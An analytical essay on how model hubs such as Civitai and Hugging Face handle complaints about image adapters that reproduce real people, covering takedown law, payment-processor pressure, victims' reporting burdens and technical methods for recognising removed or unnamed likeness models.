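A copyright reviewer can compare two works, but someone reviewing a likeness model may have only a complaint, a page with a few pictures, and a model file that can generate images of a person in any situation. The table lists some ways the complaint could be mistaken.

| What the model really is | What a reviewer can settle from the file and its page | What only the parties know |
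|---|---|---|
| A model of a namesake | Whether it draws the complainant's face | Usually nothing that matters |
| A model of a lookalike | How close the resemblance is | Whose photographs the uploader used |
| A film character with the actor's face | Whether the face is recognisable without the costume | Whether the actor gave permission |
| A model made by its subject or with her consent | Very little | Who the uploader is, and what the subject agreed to |
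| Satire of a politician | Whether the output is realistic or a caricature | What people do with the model |
| Research material | Whether the file generates faces or only recognises them | Who uses it, and for what |
| A general model that can also draw the complainant | Whether it draws her better than its base model does | Usually nothing that matters |

A photograph from the complainant resolves most cases of mistaken names, but lookalikes are harder. If one identical twin agrees to a model of herself, the model will also reproduce her sister, and testing it will not show which of them posed for the training photographs. The uploader could settle this by showing those photographs to the hub.

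Complaints about general models are easier to check. A reviewer can run the base model twice with the same prompt and the same random starting noise, once with the adapter and once without. If the base model already draws the actress and the adapter only changes the lighting, the complaint is about the base model. The reviewer also has to try likely trigger words.

A reviewer who knows all the facts about a model of a film character may still need a rule to decide whether to remove it. Civitai's ban covers characters with an actor's face, so removing such a model there is correct, but removing the same file from a hub that allows fan art would be over-removal.

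Consent depends most on facts outside the file. The NO FAKES Act would help a little, because it would require a licence to be in writing and describe the intended uses, and would limit it to ten years during the person's life. A hub could ask the uploader for the licence, but would still have to decide whether the signature was genuine. If a performer sells a model of herself, a rival or former partner could pose as her and demand its removal, as false owners did in the copyright notices Seng studied. If the hub lets uploaders verify themselves with a selfie, she can answer within minutes.

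A reviewer can't verify a claim of satire or research from the file alone, because the same adapter could also be used for abuse. The hub could stop downloads while it asks the uploader for an explanation. This protects the complainant almost as well as deletion and makes a mistake easier to correct. If the model produces sexual content depicting a private person, the hub has little reason to restore downloads without good evidence of consent.

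### Singing models of Xi and Biden

Hosts can treat politicians unevenly. Hugging Face removed models that made Xi Jinping sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. One of the removed models had Xi's name in its title. Another was named after Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear his critics compare him to, so a moderator had to know about the comparison to recognise whom the model depicted.

Hugging Face's stated reasons don't explain the difference very well. Its rule against impersonation without consent applies to Biden as much as to Xi. The licence that forbade political use would justify the difference only if the Biden models used other software. 404 Media questioned whether the company was enforcing its rules selectively, because the removals came to light weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China was blocking its site. The timing is suggestive, but a more ordinary explanation would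 be that Hugging Face waits for reports, and somebody complained about the Xi models but nobody complained about the Biden ones.

Whether Hugging Face removed too much or too little also depends on the rule. If every model of a real person needs consent, Hugging Face should have removed the Biden models too. If satire of political leaders is allowed, it should probably have kept both. Under either rule, a notice system may better protect a politician whose government or supporters send many complaints than one who is mocked just as often but doesn't complain.

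### The dispute over free expression

Free-speech advocates have long argued that people can use takedown notices to suppress criticism, as Erickson and Kretschmer note. One service told Urban and colleagues that US copyright law was "an excellent mechanism for censorship." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act, partly because they covered tools for making replicas as well as the replicas themselves.

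The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, warns in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) that the bill's requirement of a notarised signature on a counter-notice could make it harder to fight takedown requests sent in bad faith. Many performers work under stage names, and some would rather lose a model than reveal their legal names. Platforms would also have a strong incentive to comply because, by the group's account, they would face damages of at most $25,000 per work if they follow the bill's procedures and up to $750,000 if they don't.

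Supporters reply that the bill already protects speech. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports that the latest version added the counter-notice procedure and further exclusions for libraries and research institutions. SAG-AFTRA (the US actors' union), Disney, and the film and recording industries' trade associations supported an earlier version. The head of the recording industry's association says the new bill protects people's voices and likenesses while "securing freedom of expression". The exclusions answer part of the objection, but an independent researcher may not belong to a covered institution.

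Survivors' groups disagree about takedown. RAINN, which runs the US national sexual assault hotline, backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based abuse, supported making it a crime to publish such images but warned that people could easily misuse the removal procedure. Harlan and colleagues' argument for removing intimate images first is also convincing for a sexual model of a private woman, but it is weaker for a non-sexual model of a president during an election, because a satirist could lose the only weeks when the satire matters.

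Identity checks would stop some false notices, but victims and uploaders both have reason to fear the checks. A victim may not want to send her passport to a website that hosts sexual models of her, and an uploader may not want an angry complainant to know his address. One service suggested to Urban and colleagues that a proxy could handle counter-notices. The uploader could then contest the complaint and accept legal responsibility if he lost, without revealing his identity to the complainant. A similar intermediary could verify victims' identities without giving their documents to the hub.

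Penalties for false notices can also frighten away people with valid complaints. Under US copyright law, the victim of a false notice can recover only the losses he proves, and most services consider such lawsuits too slow and expensive to be worthwhile. The NO FAKES Act's fixed penalty of $25,000 would be a much stronger deterrent, but only for people who knowingly lie. It wouldn't punish a woman who mistakes a lookalike for herself, which seems right.

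Seng proposes a milder sanction, in which the host would put notices from senders with a record of mistakes in a slower queue. This would suit companies that search for stolen pictures on behalf of many creators, because they send enough notices to have a record. It would not affect a former partner who sends one malicious complaint, so the hub would still need to hear from the uploader in such cases. In Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment, giving uploaders an independent appeal at the host's expense reduced wrongful removals from 35% to 19%.

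## What moves a hub to act and what reporting costs victims

In Fiala and Husovec's experiment, hosts made fewer wrongful removals once such a removal could cost them a fee. Real hubs also worry about journalists, suppliers and the companies that handle their card payments. Earlier, a host that cared only about its own costs removed a file if q × L > B. With these worries included, it removes the file if

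q × L + R + P > B + c.

As before, q × L is the expected legal penalty for ignoring a notice, and B is the value to the host of keeping the file. R is the expected damage to the host's reputation, P is the expected cost of trouble with payment companies, and c is what the host spends reviewing a notice before removing anything.

A large penalty for leaving unlawful files up gives a hub reason to remove lawful ones too, and someone who can send notices for free can easily exploit this. Without a penalty, a hub may still act when a journalist or business partner is paying attention. Otherwise, even a valid complaint isn't worth the hub's effort to read.

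Cheaper reviews would only partly prevent over-removal. Suppose a moderator checks a notice and is 99% sure the file is lawful. Under the NO FAKES Act, a host that follows the Act's procedures would pay at most $25,000 for wrongly keeping a file. At that maximum, the 1% chance of a mistake gives keeping the file an expected cost of $250. Few hobbyists' uploads are worth that much to a hub.

The formula doesn't include the harm to the person depicted. A host that considers only its own costs will ignore that harm unless a court, a journalist or a business partner makes ignoring it expensive.

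### Paid requests for models of real people

Likeness models had some value to Civitai. When it banned them, the company told users that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content". It had also built a feature, called bounties, that let users pay each other to make such models. A user described the model they wanted, and others competed to make it for a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which cost a dollar per thousand.

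In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected the 4,847 bounties that were publicly listed and dated from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. About 61% asked for an adapter. They found 323 bounties requesting depictions of real people, of which 290 (90%) targeted women, 32 men and one a non-binary person. Actors were the largest group, followed by influencers and adult performers. The 323 include requests for finished pictures as well as models, so they aren't a count of commissioned likeness models.

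The researchers used Civitai's own ratings of the example images to separate explicit requests from the rest. For requests with tame images, a language model screened the text and pictures, and a person checked every request it flagged as a deepfake. This produced 299 requests. For explicit requests, the model read only the titles and descriptions because it refused to process the pictures. It would have missed a request that identified a woman only by her photograph, so the 24 explicit deepfake requests they found are probably an undercount. The tame requests weren't necessarily harmless, since someone can use an adapter commissioned with clothed pictures to make nudes.

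On some of these pages, Civitai displayed a notice that allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted, or her legal representative, a way to request the bounty's removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but on only 58.3% of the explicit ones, which broke Civitai's rules at the time. So 10 of the 24 explicit pages lacked the removal option. There were few explicit pages, but the gap between the two groups is too large to put down to chance. The study can't show how many people used the option successfully, because its collection would not include bounties Civitai had already removed.

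A bounty could have given the person depicted an unusual chance to object before a model of her existed, but only if she knew about the site and watched it. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one early bounty for a private person with no significant public presence online, who had little reason to look there.

Civitai would have found it easier to watch the people who posted the requests, because the most active 20% of those who asked for deepfakes posted about 56% of the deepfake requests. Claims of consent were harder to deal with. In three bounties, the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. In a fourth, the requester said the pictures showed their wife, but only after other users questioned the request. Civitai gave the supposed wife no way to confirm the claim.

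### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Bad publicity affected Civitai partly through its suppliers. In late 2023, after 404 Media investigated the site, Civitai introduced a filter on its image generator. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that the filter blocked requests for nudes of some very famous women but let through nudes of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied computing power for the generator, then stopped doing business with Civitai. Likeness models stayed on the site for another year and a half.

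Payment companies had a greater effect. When Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, it told users that "some things have to change in order to continue operating", according to 404 Media. It lost its card processor anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai announced on 19 May that card payments would pause on 23 May. Civitai already knew this when it announced the ban on likeness models on 22 May. It called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", so it was trying to win a new processor rather than keep the old one.

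Civitai also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act, but neither explains the ban well on its own. The US president had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that week, but its removal duties didn't apply to platforms for another year, and it probably doesn't cover model files. Neither law required Civitai to delete a clothed picture of Harrison Ford. The new laws may have mattered mainly because they made payment companies more cautious.

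A company that announces an unpopular rule has a reason to blame somebody else, so Civitai's explanation alone is weak evidence. But the order of events supports it, and 404 Media reported that Tensor.Art gave the same reason for its own restrictions seven weeks later. According to LA Weekly, Civitai's chief executive said that the company had looked for a processor willing to take high-risk businesses rather than remove explicit content, which suggests that pornography was worth more to Civitai than likeness models were.

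Payment pressure works differently from a notice because the processor threatens to stop serving the whole site rather than charging the host for each file. Suppose a hub takes $1 million a month in card payments, including $50,000 from likeness models. If keeping those models adds more than five percentage points to the chance of losing card payments, the hub earns more by deleting them all. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hub might suddenly ban a category it had defended for years.

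They also help explain why the ban was so broad. To keep the harmless models, Civitai would have had to review about 34,000 files and persuade a wary payment processor that it had judged them correctly. Deleting everything was easier, so Civitai also removed models made with their subjects' consent.

Good moderation can bring in money once a payment processor is scrutinizing a site. In October 2025 Civitai made Civitai Green, its safe-for-work version, a separate service that accepted card payments through the processor Stripe. The company's own account, *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), credits this to its moderation system, which includes software for detecting celebrities, and calls the system "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center". It also says that new software let Civitai add the content categories payment processors wanted in April 2025 in hours, when the old system would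 have needed weeks of engineering. The company is praising its own work, though, and Stripe may simply have been willing to serve a site without pornography. Ghosh and colleagues, writing after the ban, said that deepfakes still appeared to be present on Civitai, so better relations with a processor don't prove that enforcement is complete.

A payment processor has no leverage over a site that takes no money, such as a mirror archive that volunteers run at their own expense. Processors also aren't accountable to the people whose work or likeness is at stake. An uploader can't send a processor a counter-notice, and a woman can't require it to act when a site keeps hosting a model of her.

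### Why Hugging Face waits for reports

Payment companies don't seem to have put similar pressure on Hugging Face. Its rules already prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, so the difficulty with sexual likeness models is enforcement. According to Transformer, several Hugging Face executives wrote in *Teen Vogue* in 2024 that deepfake pornography was a "massively harmful practice" and that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". The company relies largely on its users to report sexual likeness models.

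There is a reasonable case for hubs to wait for reports before acting. Hugging Face hosts over 2.9 million models, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 240 people a year. Requiring approval before publication would also delay much ordinary research. Gorwa and Veale add that hubs have small staffs and hesitate over dual-use models, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. If a hub removes an image editor because some people misuse it, harmless users lose it too, and somebody can publish the same weights elsewhere.

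The case is much weaker for an adapter that reproduces one actress and is stored in a folder of pornographic models. The file may have some innocent use, but Hugging Face's own rule is based on whether she consented, not on whether every use is harmful. Scale is also a poor reason to ignore a notice, because the person who sends it has already found the file, and a company valued at over $4.5 billion could hire more moderators.

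Gorwa and Veale conclude from their case studies that legal, commercial and policy pressure drives much of the moderation on hubs. They think regulation could reach otherwise scattered developers and users through hubs, provided that hubs put enough resources into moderating fairly.

#### Senator Hassan's questions

Pressure on Hugging Face grew in the summer of 2026, when Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to its chief executive after AI Forensics published its findings on image editors. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites a statement that Hugging Face reportedly made to *WIRED*. In it, the company said it had no technical means of filtering users' prompts or checking the finished pictures everywhere on the site. It also acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted, and said it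 was working on this.

The claim about filtering is plausible for Spaces, because thousands of developers write their own code for them and Hugging Face has no single point where it could insert a filter. But individual developers can add one, and a few have. The claim also concerns the pictures that people generate on the site, and difficulty filtering those would not stop Hugging Face from deleting an adapter after someone reports its exact address.

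Senator Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had tried either measure and what specific limitations had prevented it. She also asked the company to describe how a person can notify it that a model or Space was used to make intimate images of them. She requested answers by 20 August 2026. None of the four reasons in the site's reporting menu mentions intimate images or a person's likeness, so a complainant must choose one of them and explain her case herself.

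A letter of this kind carries no penalty, so it puts pressure on the company mainly through its reputation. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online. Unlike the letter, these referrals could eventually have legal consequences.

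The EU's ban on nudifying systems could also raise the expected penalty. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers systems designed to make nudified images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban gives Hugging Face a stronger reason to fix its editors than to search for adapters. If its moderators have limited time, the ban could lead them to spend less of it on likeness models.

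### What a stricter law might cost

CCIA's *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025) estimates that the 2025 version of the bill would cost a start-up $500,000 up front, plus $1.14 million a year. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a technology trade group that opposes the bill. It based the estimate on an invented company, SmallTech.

| Task | CCIA's assumptions | Cost |
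|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting existing files | 10 million files at 5 cents each | $500,000 once |
| Fingerprinting new uploads | 1 million files a month at 5 cents each | $600,000 a year |
| Handling notices | 5,000 a month, at 15 minutes each and $36 an hour | $540,000 a year |

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The five-cent price is an upper figure based on a 2017 filing by Audible Magic, which sells fingerprinting. CCIA gives no evidence that one upload in 200 would attract a notice. If one in 2,000 did, the notices would cost $54,000 a year and the annual total would fall to $654,000. If the assumptions hold, the first-year cost of $1.64 million would be a serious burden, at 19% of the $8.7 million that CCIA says a typical young company has after an early round of investment.

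A model hub has far fewer files than SmallTech. Fingerprinting Civitai's 221,304 adapters at five cents each would have cost about $11,000, though that price is for pictures, sound and video, and model files might cost more. If each of its roughly 34,000 likeness models had attracted a notice, handling them at CCIA's rate would have been a one-time cost of about $310,000. A reviewer who has to load and test each adapter could easily need an hour instead of 15 minutes, which would raise the total to $1.24 million.

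Civitai also hosts millions of pictures, so CCIA's estimate is more realistic for that part of its business. But the 2026 bill might not require hubs to fingerprint model files at all. It also includes counter-notices, which CCIA criticised the earlier version for lacking. These would make some wrongful removals easier to correct, but the hub would have to pay someone to read them.

CCIA is more convincing when it argues that such costs favour large companies, which can spread them over many more users. Rather than pay for a filter, a small hub might stop accepting models from the public. That would leave fewer places where a likeness model can appear, but it would also hurt everyone who used the hub for something else.

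### What reporting costs the person depicted

CCIA's estimate includes the 15 minutes a host spends on a notice but not the time of the person who sends it. She has to search the hubs, record each model's address, fill in the forms and check later whether the files have stayed down. If this takes two hours a week, and her time is worth the same $36 an hour as a moderator's, it costs her about $3,700 a year. The two hours are a guess that is probably too high for a private woman with one model on one hub, but may be much too low for an actress if volunteers keep uploading models of her.

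Reporting can also be distressing. To identify a model of herself, a victim may have to look at sample images that show her naked, and she may see them again each time she checks for new copies. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who was the subject of a Civitai bounty, told 404 Media that she had dealt with misuse of her image for years but had never imagined this. "I don't know what measures I could take," she said, and she worried about the effect on her mental health. Civitai had a procedure for removing likenesses, at least by the time researchers studied the site, but it is little use to victims who don't know about it.

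Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 victims about pictures, not models. The victims described reporting forms that forced complicated experiences into narrow categories, and platforms that hardly explained their decisions. Hugging Face's menu may well cause the same frustration. But 13 interviews can't show how common these problems are. People whose reports succeeded at once may see no reason to volunteer for a study, which would make reporting look worse than it usually is. The study also misses people who never discovered the abuse, so the problem looks smaller than it is. Interviews also can't establish whether a report caused a removal, because the victim sees only that the material has gone.

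People also don't reliably remember how many hours they spent. A victims' helpline could get better figures if it asked people to record the time spent and the result whenever they send a report. Researchers could then use a few hundred of these diaries from people who reported models to replace the guess of two hours with a measurement.

#### Proving who she is without drawing attention

A current photograph is often the most relevant proof of identity in a complaint about a likeness model, because the reviewer has to compare the complainant's face with the model's output. Someone trying to train a better model would need the same kind of photograph. A woman who distrusts a hub that has already published a model of her has good reason to hesitate before sending it more pictures.

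She may also fear that a report will make things worse. An ordinary report on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, which she can avoid by writing to the company's safety address instead, as a spokeswoman quoted in Transformer recommends. But even if the hub keeps her name secret, an uploader who loses a model of one private person can probably guess who complained. Gorwa and Veale describe an artist's complaint to Civitai that backfired. The artist objected to the use of their work, not their face, but a woman who heard of the case might reasonably decide not to report.

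Some abusers want a reaction. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, wrote that their deeper purpose is to humiliate women, especially those with "the temerity to speak out", as quoted in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. A woman who has been attacked for speaking publicly may expect a public complaint to provoke more abuse. Nobody can calculate from individual accounts how many women stay silent for this reason, but if only one victim in ten complains, a hub that counts its notices will greatly underestimate how many people its models harm and see little reason to hire more reviewers.

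#### A celebrity with agents and a private person

A film star can pass most of this work to others. Her agent or lawyer can prove that they represent her and send the notices, so she doesn't have to look at the pictures. Civitai's notice on bounties let a legal representative ask for removal. Her complaint also carries more weight with the host, because she can afford to sue and newspapers will report what she says. In the formula, both q and R are higher for her than for an unknown woman with the same complaint.

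A famous woman also has more to remove. Strangers want models of her, upload new ones and save old ones, so her representatives may have to keep searching for years. A private woman may need only one successful notice, but she has to recognise the problem, learn how hubs work and write the notice herself. Alves had some of the problems of both. She was well known enough for strangers to offer money for a model of her, but she didn't know where to get help.

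Paid removal services could fill part of this gap, mainly because they can search for many clients at once. Suppose it takes ten hours a week to go through a hub's new models. A woman who searches only for herself has to spend all ten, but a company with 100 clients spends the same ten hours for all of them, or six minutes per client. The company might also learn which accounts keep uploading such models and report them together.

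These services can send mistaken notices if they automate the search too far, as companies working for OnlyFans creators did. A company that charges by the notice would have a reason to send too many, while one that charges a monthly fee would lose customers if the problem were solved. A celebrity could easily afford a service that cost $100 a month, but a student might have to cancel it while copies of the model were still appearing.

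A publicly funded helpline could offer private people the same saving without charging them. It could also act as the intermediary between victims and hubs, so a victim would have to prove her identity only once. The helpline would still need her photograph, or some other reliable way to recognise her in a model whose title doesn't mention her.

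## Whether software can recognise a removed model or the person in it

Software can easily block an exact copy of a removed model. It can probably recognise many altered copies too, although researchers have tested this mainly on language models and image classifiers. Recognising a person in an unlabelled adapter is much harder. The best methods do well in laboratory tests, but if a large hub ran them on every file, most of their flags would probably be false alarms. They are far more useful for checking a file that somebody has already reported.

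### Exact copies

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the files compared are identical. Renaming a file or uploading it to another hub doesn't change its hash. Looking up a hash takes almost no time, even on a site as large as Hugging Face. The site listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing the ancestry of language models.

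404 Media recognised the renamed Civitai models on Hugging Face this way. A moderator who removes one set of files could use the same check to find duplicate repositories.

Exact hashes miss altered copies, and some alterations are innocent, such as saving the weights in a more compact format or editing the training notes stored in the file. A hub can hash the weights separately from the notes, but this helps only if the notes are all that changed.

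### Altered and merged copies

To recognise an altered copy, software has to measure how similar two files are. For adapters, the natural thing to compare is the product BA, which is what the adapter adds to the base model. Many different pairs of A and B have the same product, as Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, point out. If D₁ and D₂ are the products from two adapters, their cosine similarity is

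cos(D₁, D₂) = ⟨D₁, D₂⟩ ÷ (‖D₁‖ × ‖D₂‖).

The program computes ⟨D₁, D₂⟩ by multiplying each number in D₁ by the number in the same position in D₂ and adding up the results. It then divides by the sizes of D₁ and D₂ to remove the effect of each adapter's overall strength. The resulting cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Rounding every number slightly would change the hash completely but barely affect the cosine.

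Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, combined this measure with three others in a tool for language models. A compressed copy of one model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. They also compared 15 public models with eight possible parents each. The tool found the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the actual false-match rate could still be almost 3%.

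The closest evidence for image adapters is *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers trained a detector to tell from an adapter's weights whether it depicts children, youths or adults. Heavily compressing the adapters hardly affected the detector's accuracy. This suggests that the main directions in an adapter survive compression, but the detector sorted adapters by age group and didn't match copies to originals.

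Merging makes recognition harder. If someone adds a likeness adapter to the base weights and saves the sum as a checkpoint, a hub that knows the base can subtract the base weights to recover the adapter's changes, since (W + BA) − W = BA. The difference has a low rank, no higher than the adapter's own, and *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) uses this to work out which models descend from which. But many uploaders don't name the base, so the hub may have to try several. If the uploader merged several adapters or trained the checkpoint further, the difference includes those changes as well.

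A program can still look for one known adapter in such a mixture. If the mixed adapters are nearly perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the mixture and a known adapter shows roughly how much of that adapter the mixture contains. Kawamoto and colleagues report detecting known adapters in sums this way, but their adapters were for image classifiers, and each one in a sum came from a different base model. Someone merging likeness models would normally combine adapters for the same base model. Separately trained adapters for the same base can resemble each other and cause false matches.

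### Retrained models

If someone trains a new model on the same 20 photographs, the new file doesn't descend from the removed one, so tools for tracing ancestry are designed to treat it as unrelated. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), for example, describes a score that separates altered descendants of a language model from independently trained models. That distinction is the right one in a dispute over who copied whose work, but the woman in the photographs wants both files removed.

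Similarity scores might sometimes find the new model anyway. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) found that adapters trained on the same artistic style had similar weights even when the training images and random starting points differed. Whether this holds for faces is an open question. Adapters trained on different women may also be similar simply because they all generate women's faces.

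In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a public set of 64,974 adapters that depict 9,256 invented faces, typically six adapters per face. They could predict traits such as gender and glasses from the weights, but could predict face shape much less well. They didn't test whether the adapters with the most similar weights depict the same person, but researchers could use the same set to find out. If those adapters usually do, a hub could use one removed model to find others of the same person without having a photograph of them.

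Such fingerprints would work only among adapters for the same base model. Under Kawamoto and colleagues' theory, two adapters trained for the same task on different base models would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.01. If this also holds for image generators, a hub's fingerprints would stop working whenever hobbyists moved to a new base model and remade their models, as many did when Flux came out in 2024.

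### Checking a model for one particular person

Concept verification starts with photographs of the person and asks whether a model has learned to draw her. The method in *What Lurks Within?*, called PAIA, makes no new pictures. It adds random noise, ε, to a photograph and asks the generator to predict that noise, once with the adapter and once without. It then subtracts one squared error from the other:

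d = ‖ε_adapter − ε‖² − ‖ε_base − ε‖².

If the adapter has learned her face, it should improve the prediction more for her photographs than for photographs of other people, making d unusually low for hers. PAIA calculates d at several noise levels and also for at least a hundred unrelated photographs. A standard outlier-detection program then tests whether her results stand out.

The moderator doesn't need the trigger word. The prompt has the most influence when the picture is still mostly noise, so at that stage PAIA switches off the adapter's changes to the layers that process the prompt. At lower noise levels the prompt matters less, and PAIA uses the whole adapter.

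The researchers tested PAIA on 174 celebrity adapters from Civitai, checking each against one correct and one incorrect person, and it was 94% accurate. The published rates correspond to 162 correct identifications, 12 misses and nine false alarms, so PAIA falsely matched about 5% of the incorrect people. Many of the errors across all the Civitai models in the study involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. The researchers don't report how well PAIA distinguishes between sisters or lookalikes, who would be the hardest cases for a hub.

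A single check took about eight minutes. Most of that time went on the unrelated photographs, so checking each further person against the same adapter took only 54 seconds. This is quick enough to answer a notice, but checking one adapter against a register of 1,000 people would take 15 hours and, at a 5% error rate, produce about 50 false matches.

### Finding a person nobody has named

Qiu and colleagues consider the harder case in which the moderator has only the adapter and its base model, with no name, photograph or trigger word. Their program searches for a prompt that makes the adapter draw whatever the uploader trained it to draw. Such a prompt should make the adapter's pictures resemble each other, make them differ from the base model's, and align with the adapter's main directions.

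The third property makes the search affordable. At each layer, the size of the adapter's effect on an input x is

‖BAx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

Here v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular input directions, and σ₁, σ₂, … are their strengths in descending order. A word that the text encoder turns into a vector pointing along v₁ and v₂ will have a large effect. The program scores each word by multiplying its squared alignments with these two directions, so a word must align with both to score above zero. A word with squared alignments of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.06, while one with 0.5 and 0 scores 0. The program can calculate these scores from the text alone, before it makes a picture.

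The program first scores ordinary words, common phrases and words it assembles from fragments, since text encoders often split unusual names. It keeps 50 candidates for each of up to three parts of the model. A full prompt takes three candidates from each part. Because this allows trillions of combinations, the program starts with 48 prompts, recombines and alters the best ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. It scores each prompt as a whole, because the encoding of a word depends on the words around it. It runs the whole search three times and keeps a shortlist.

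The software generates pictures only for the shortlisted prompts, making five with the adapter and five without for each prompt, from the same random noise. It drops any prompt for which the adapter's pictures vary more than the base model's. It ranks the remaining prompts by how well their adapter pictures agree with those from the other remaining prompts and how far they differ from the base model's. A reviewer receives the top-ranked prompt and its pictures.

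#### How well it works

Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between these pictures and reference pictures of the target, where zero is a perfect match and anything up to 0.3 counted as a success. For adapters of real people, the distance averaged 0.078 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.111 on the newer SDXL. The best rival method that also started without a name averaged 0.396 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate test with one correct and one incorrect target per adapter, accuracy was 98%. The published rates are consistent with one miss and one false alarm across 51 adapters, which included invented people and anime characters.

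These numbers probably overstate how well the method would find a private person. The reference pictures came from the adapters themselves, so a low distance shows only that the program found what the adapter draws, not that the drawing resembles the person. The measure also uses a general image encoder rather than a face matcher. And the real people were public figures, whose names the base models may already associate with their faces.

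The invented people in the benchmark better represent someone who was not in the base model's training data. Their average distance was 0.178 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.212 on SDXL. When the researchers replaced readable trigger names with meaningless strings, the averages rose to 0.292 and 0.358. The SDXL average of 0.358 is above the threshold, so the average result in that case was a failure.

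The researchers also trained adapters to evade the method. It missed 4% of those that could still draw their subject. That is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of evasion. They warn that failing to find a prompt doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

They didn't measure the running time. Their settings allow a shortlist of up to about 48 prompts, or 480 pictures, per adapter. If each picture takes three seconds on a graphics card that rents for a dollar an hour, generating them all takes 24 minutes and costs 40 cents. This is eight times the five cents per file that CCIA assumed for fingerprinting, and it leaves out the cost of the search. Checking 500,000 adapters would cost at least $200,000, which is more than a volunteer-run hub could afford, though a large company could pay it.

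#### Sorting files before making pictures

Running an unknown adapter can produce sexual pictures of a real person, which may be illegal if that person is a child. Africa and colleagues developed their method partly to avoid this. They extract the strongest direction that an adapter adds at each layer and train a simple classifier on harmless examples. On 957 adapters in seven categories, the classifier scored 0.976 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guessing. One category was faces, and the others included birds, scenes and textures.

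The method needs no graphics card, so a hub could use it to pick out adapters that probably depict people and run the slower search only on those. The hub could also send any that seem to depict children to specialists without generating anything. The method can't identify which person an adapter depicts.

### From the laboratory to a hub

Africa and colleagues also surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hub. Of those with a known base model, 68.7% were for Flux, 18.5% for SDXL and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Qiu and colleagues tested only SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and PAIA's tests used only Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nobody has shown that either method works on Flux, which has a different internal design. Africa and colleagues did get similar results on one version of Flux, so the weights there are at least readable.

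The adapters Qiu and colleagues trained also differ from those on the hub. All had a rank of 128, but only 1.7% of the hub's adapters had that rank and almost half had a rank of 16. Each depicted one person and was trained with carefully written captions. An uploader may put several people in one file, and the method tries to identify only the main subject. Files on a hub may also be merged, compressed or damaged, and Qiu and colleagues did not test merged or compressed adapters.

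Deliberate concealment currently seems rare. Among 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, Africa and colleagues found only 22 that combined two common signs of a hidden purpose. But uploaders have little reason to hide from tests that hubs don't run, and concealment could become more common if hubs started running them.

All these methods need the file, but some websites let visitors generate pictures with an adapter without ever releasing it. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the pictures such a site produces. Tested with five adapters, it very reliably distinguished the base model from an adapted one. An investigator could use it to challenge a site's claim that it runs an unmodified generator, but would still have to show whom the adapter depicts.

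### Matching a face to a name

Qiu and colleagues' prompt sometimes reveals the person's name. For an adapter of Brad Pitt, it included words containing "brad" and "pitt", and for an invented person called Elise Rowan, it included both names. A moderator could then search for the name. If the trigger was a meaningless string, the hub has only pictures of an unfamiliar person.

A face matcher turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two faces as the same person if their lists are close enough. The hub would compare the generated faces with photographs of people who have asked for protection. Generated faces may be harder to match than photographs. In the PAIA study, a classifier named celebrities correctly in 89% of photographs. Its accuracy was 75% when the researchers paired it with a program that searched for prompts and applied it to pictures made by adapters. Some of that drop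 may be due to prompts that failed to produce a likeness of the right person.

False matches also become more common as the register grows. Suppose a matcher wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 people registered, about 1% of unrelated faces would match somebody, rising to about 63% with a million registered.

### Why most flags would be false

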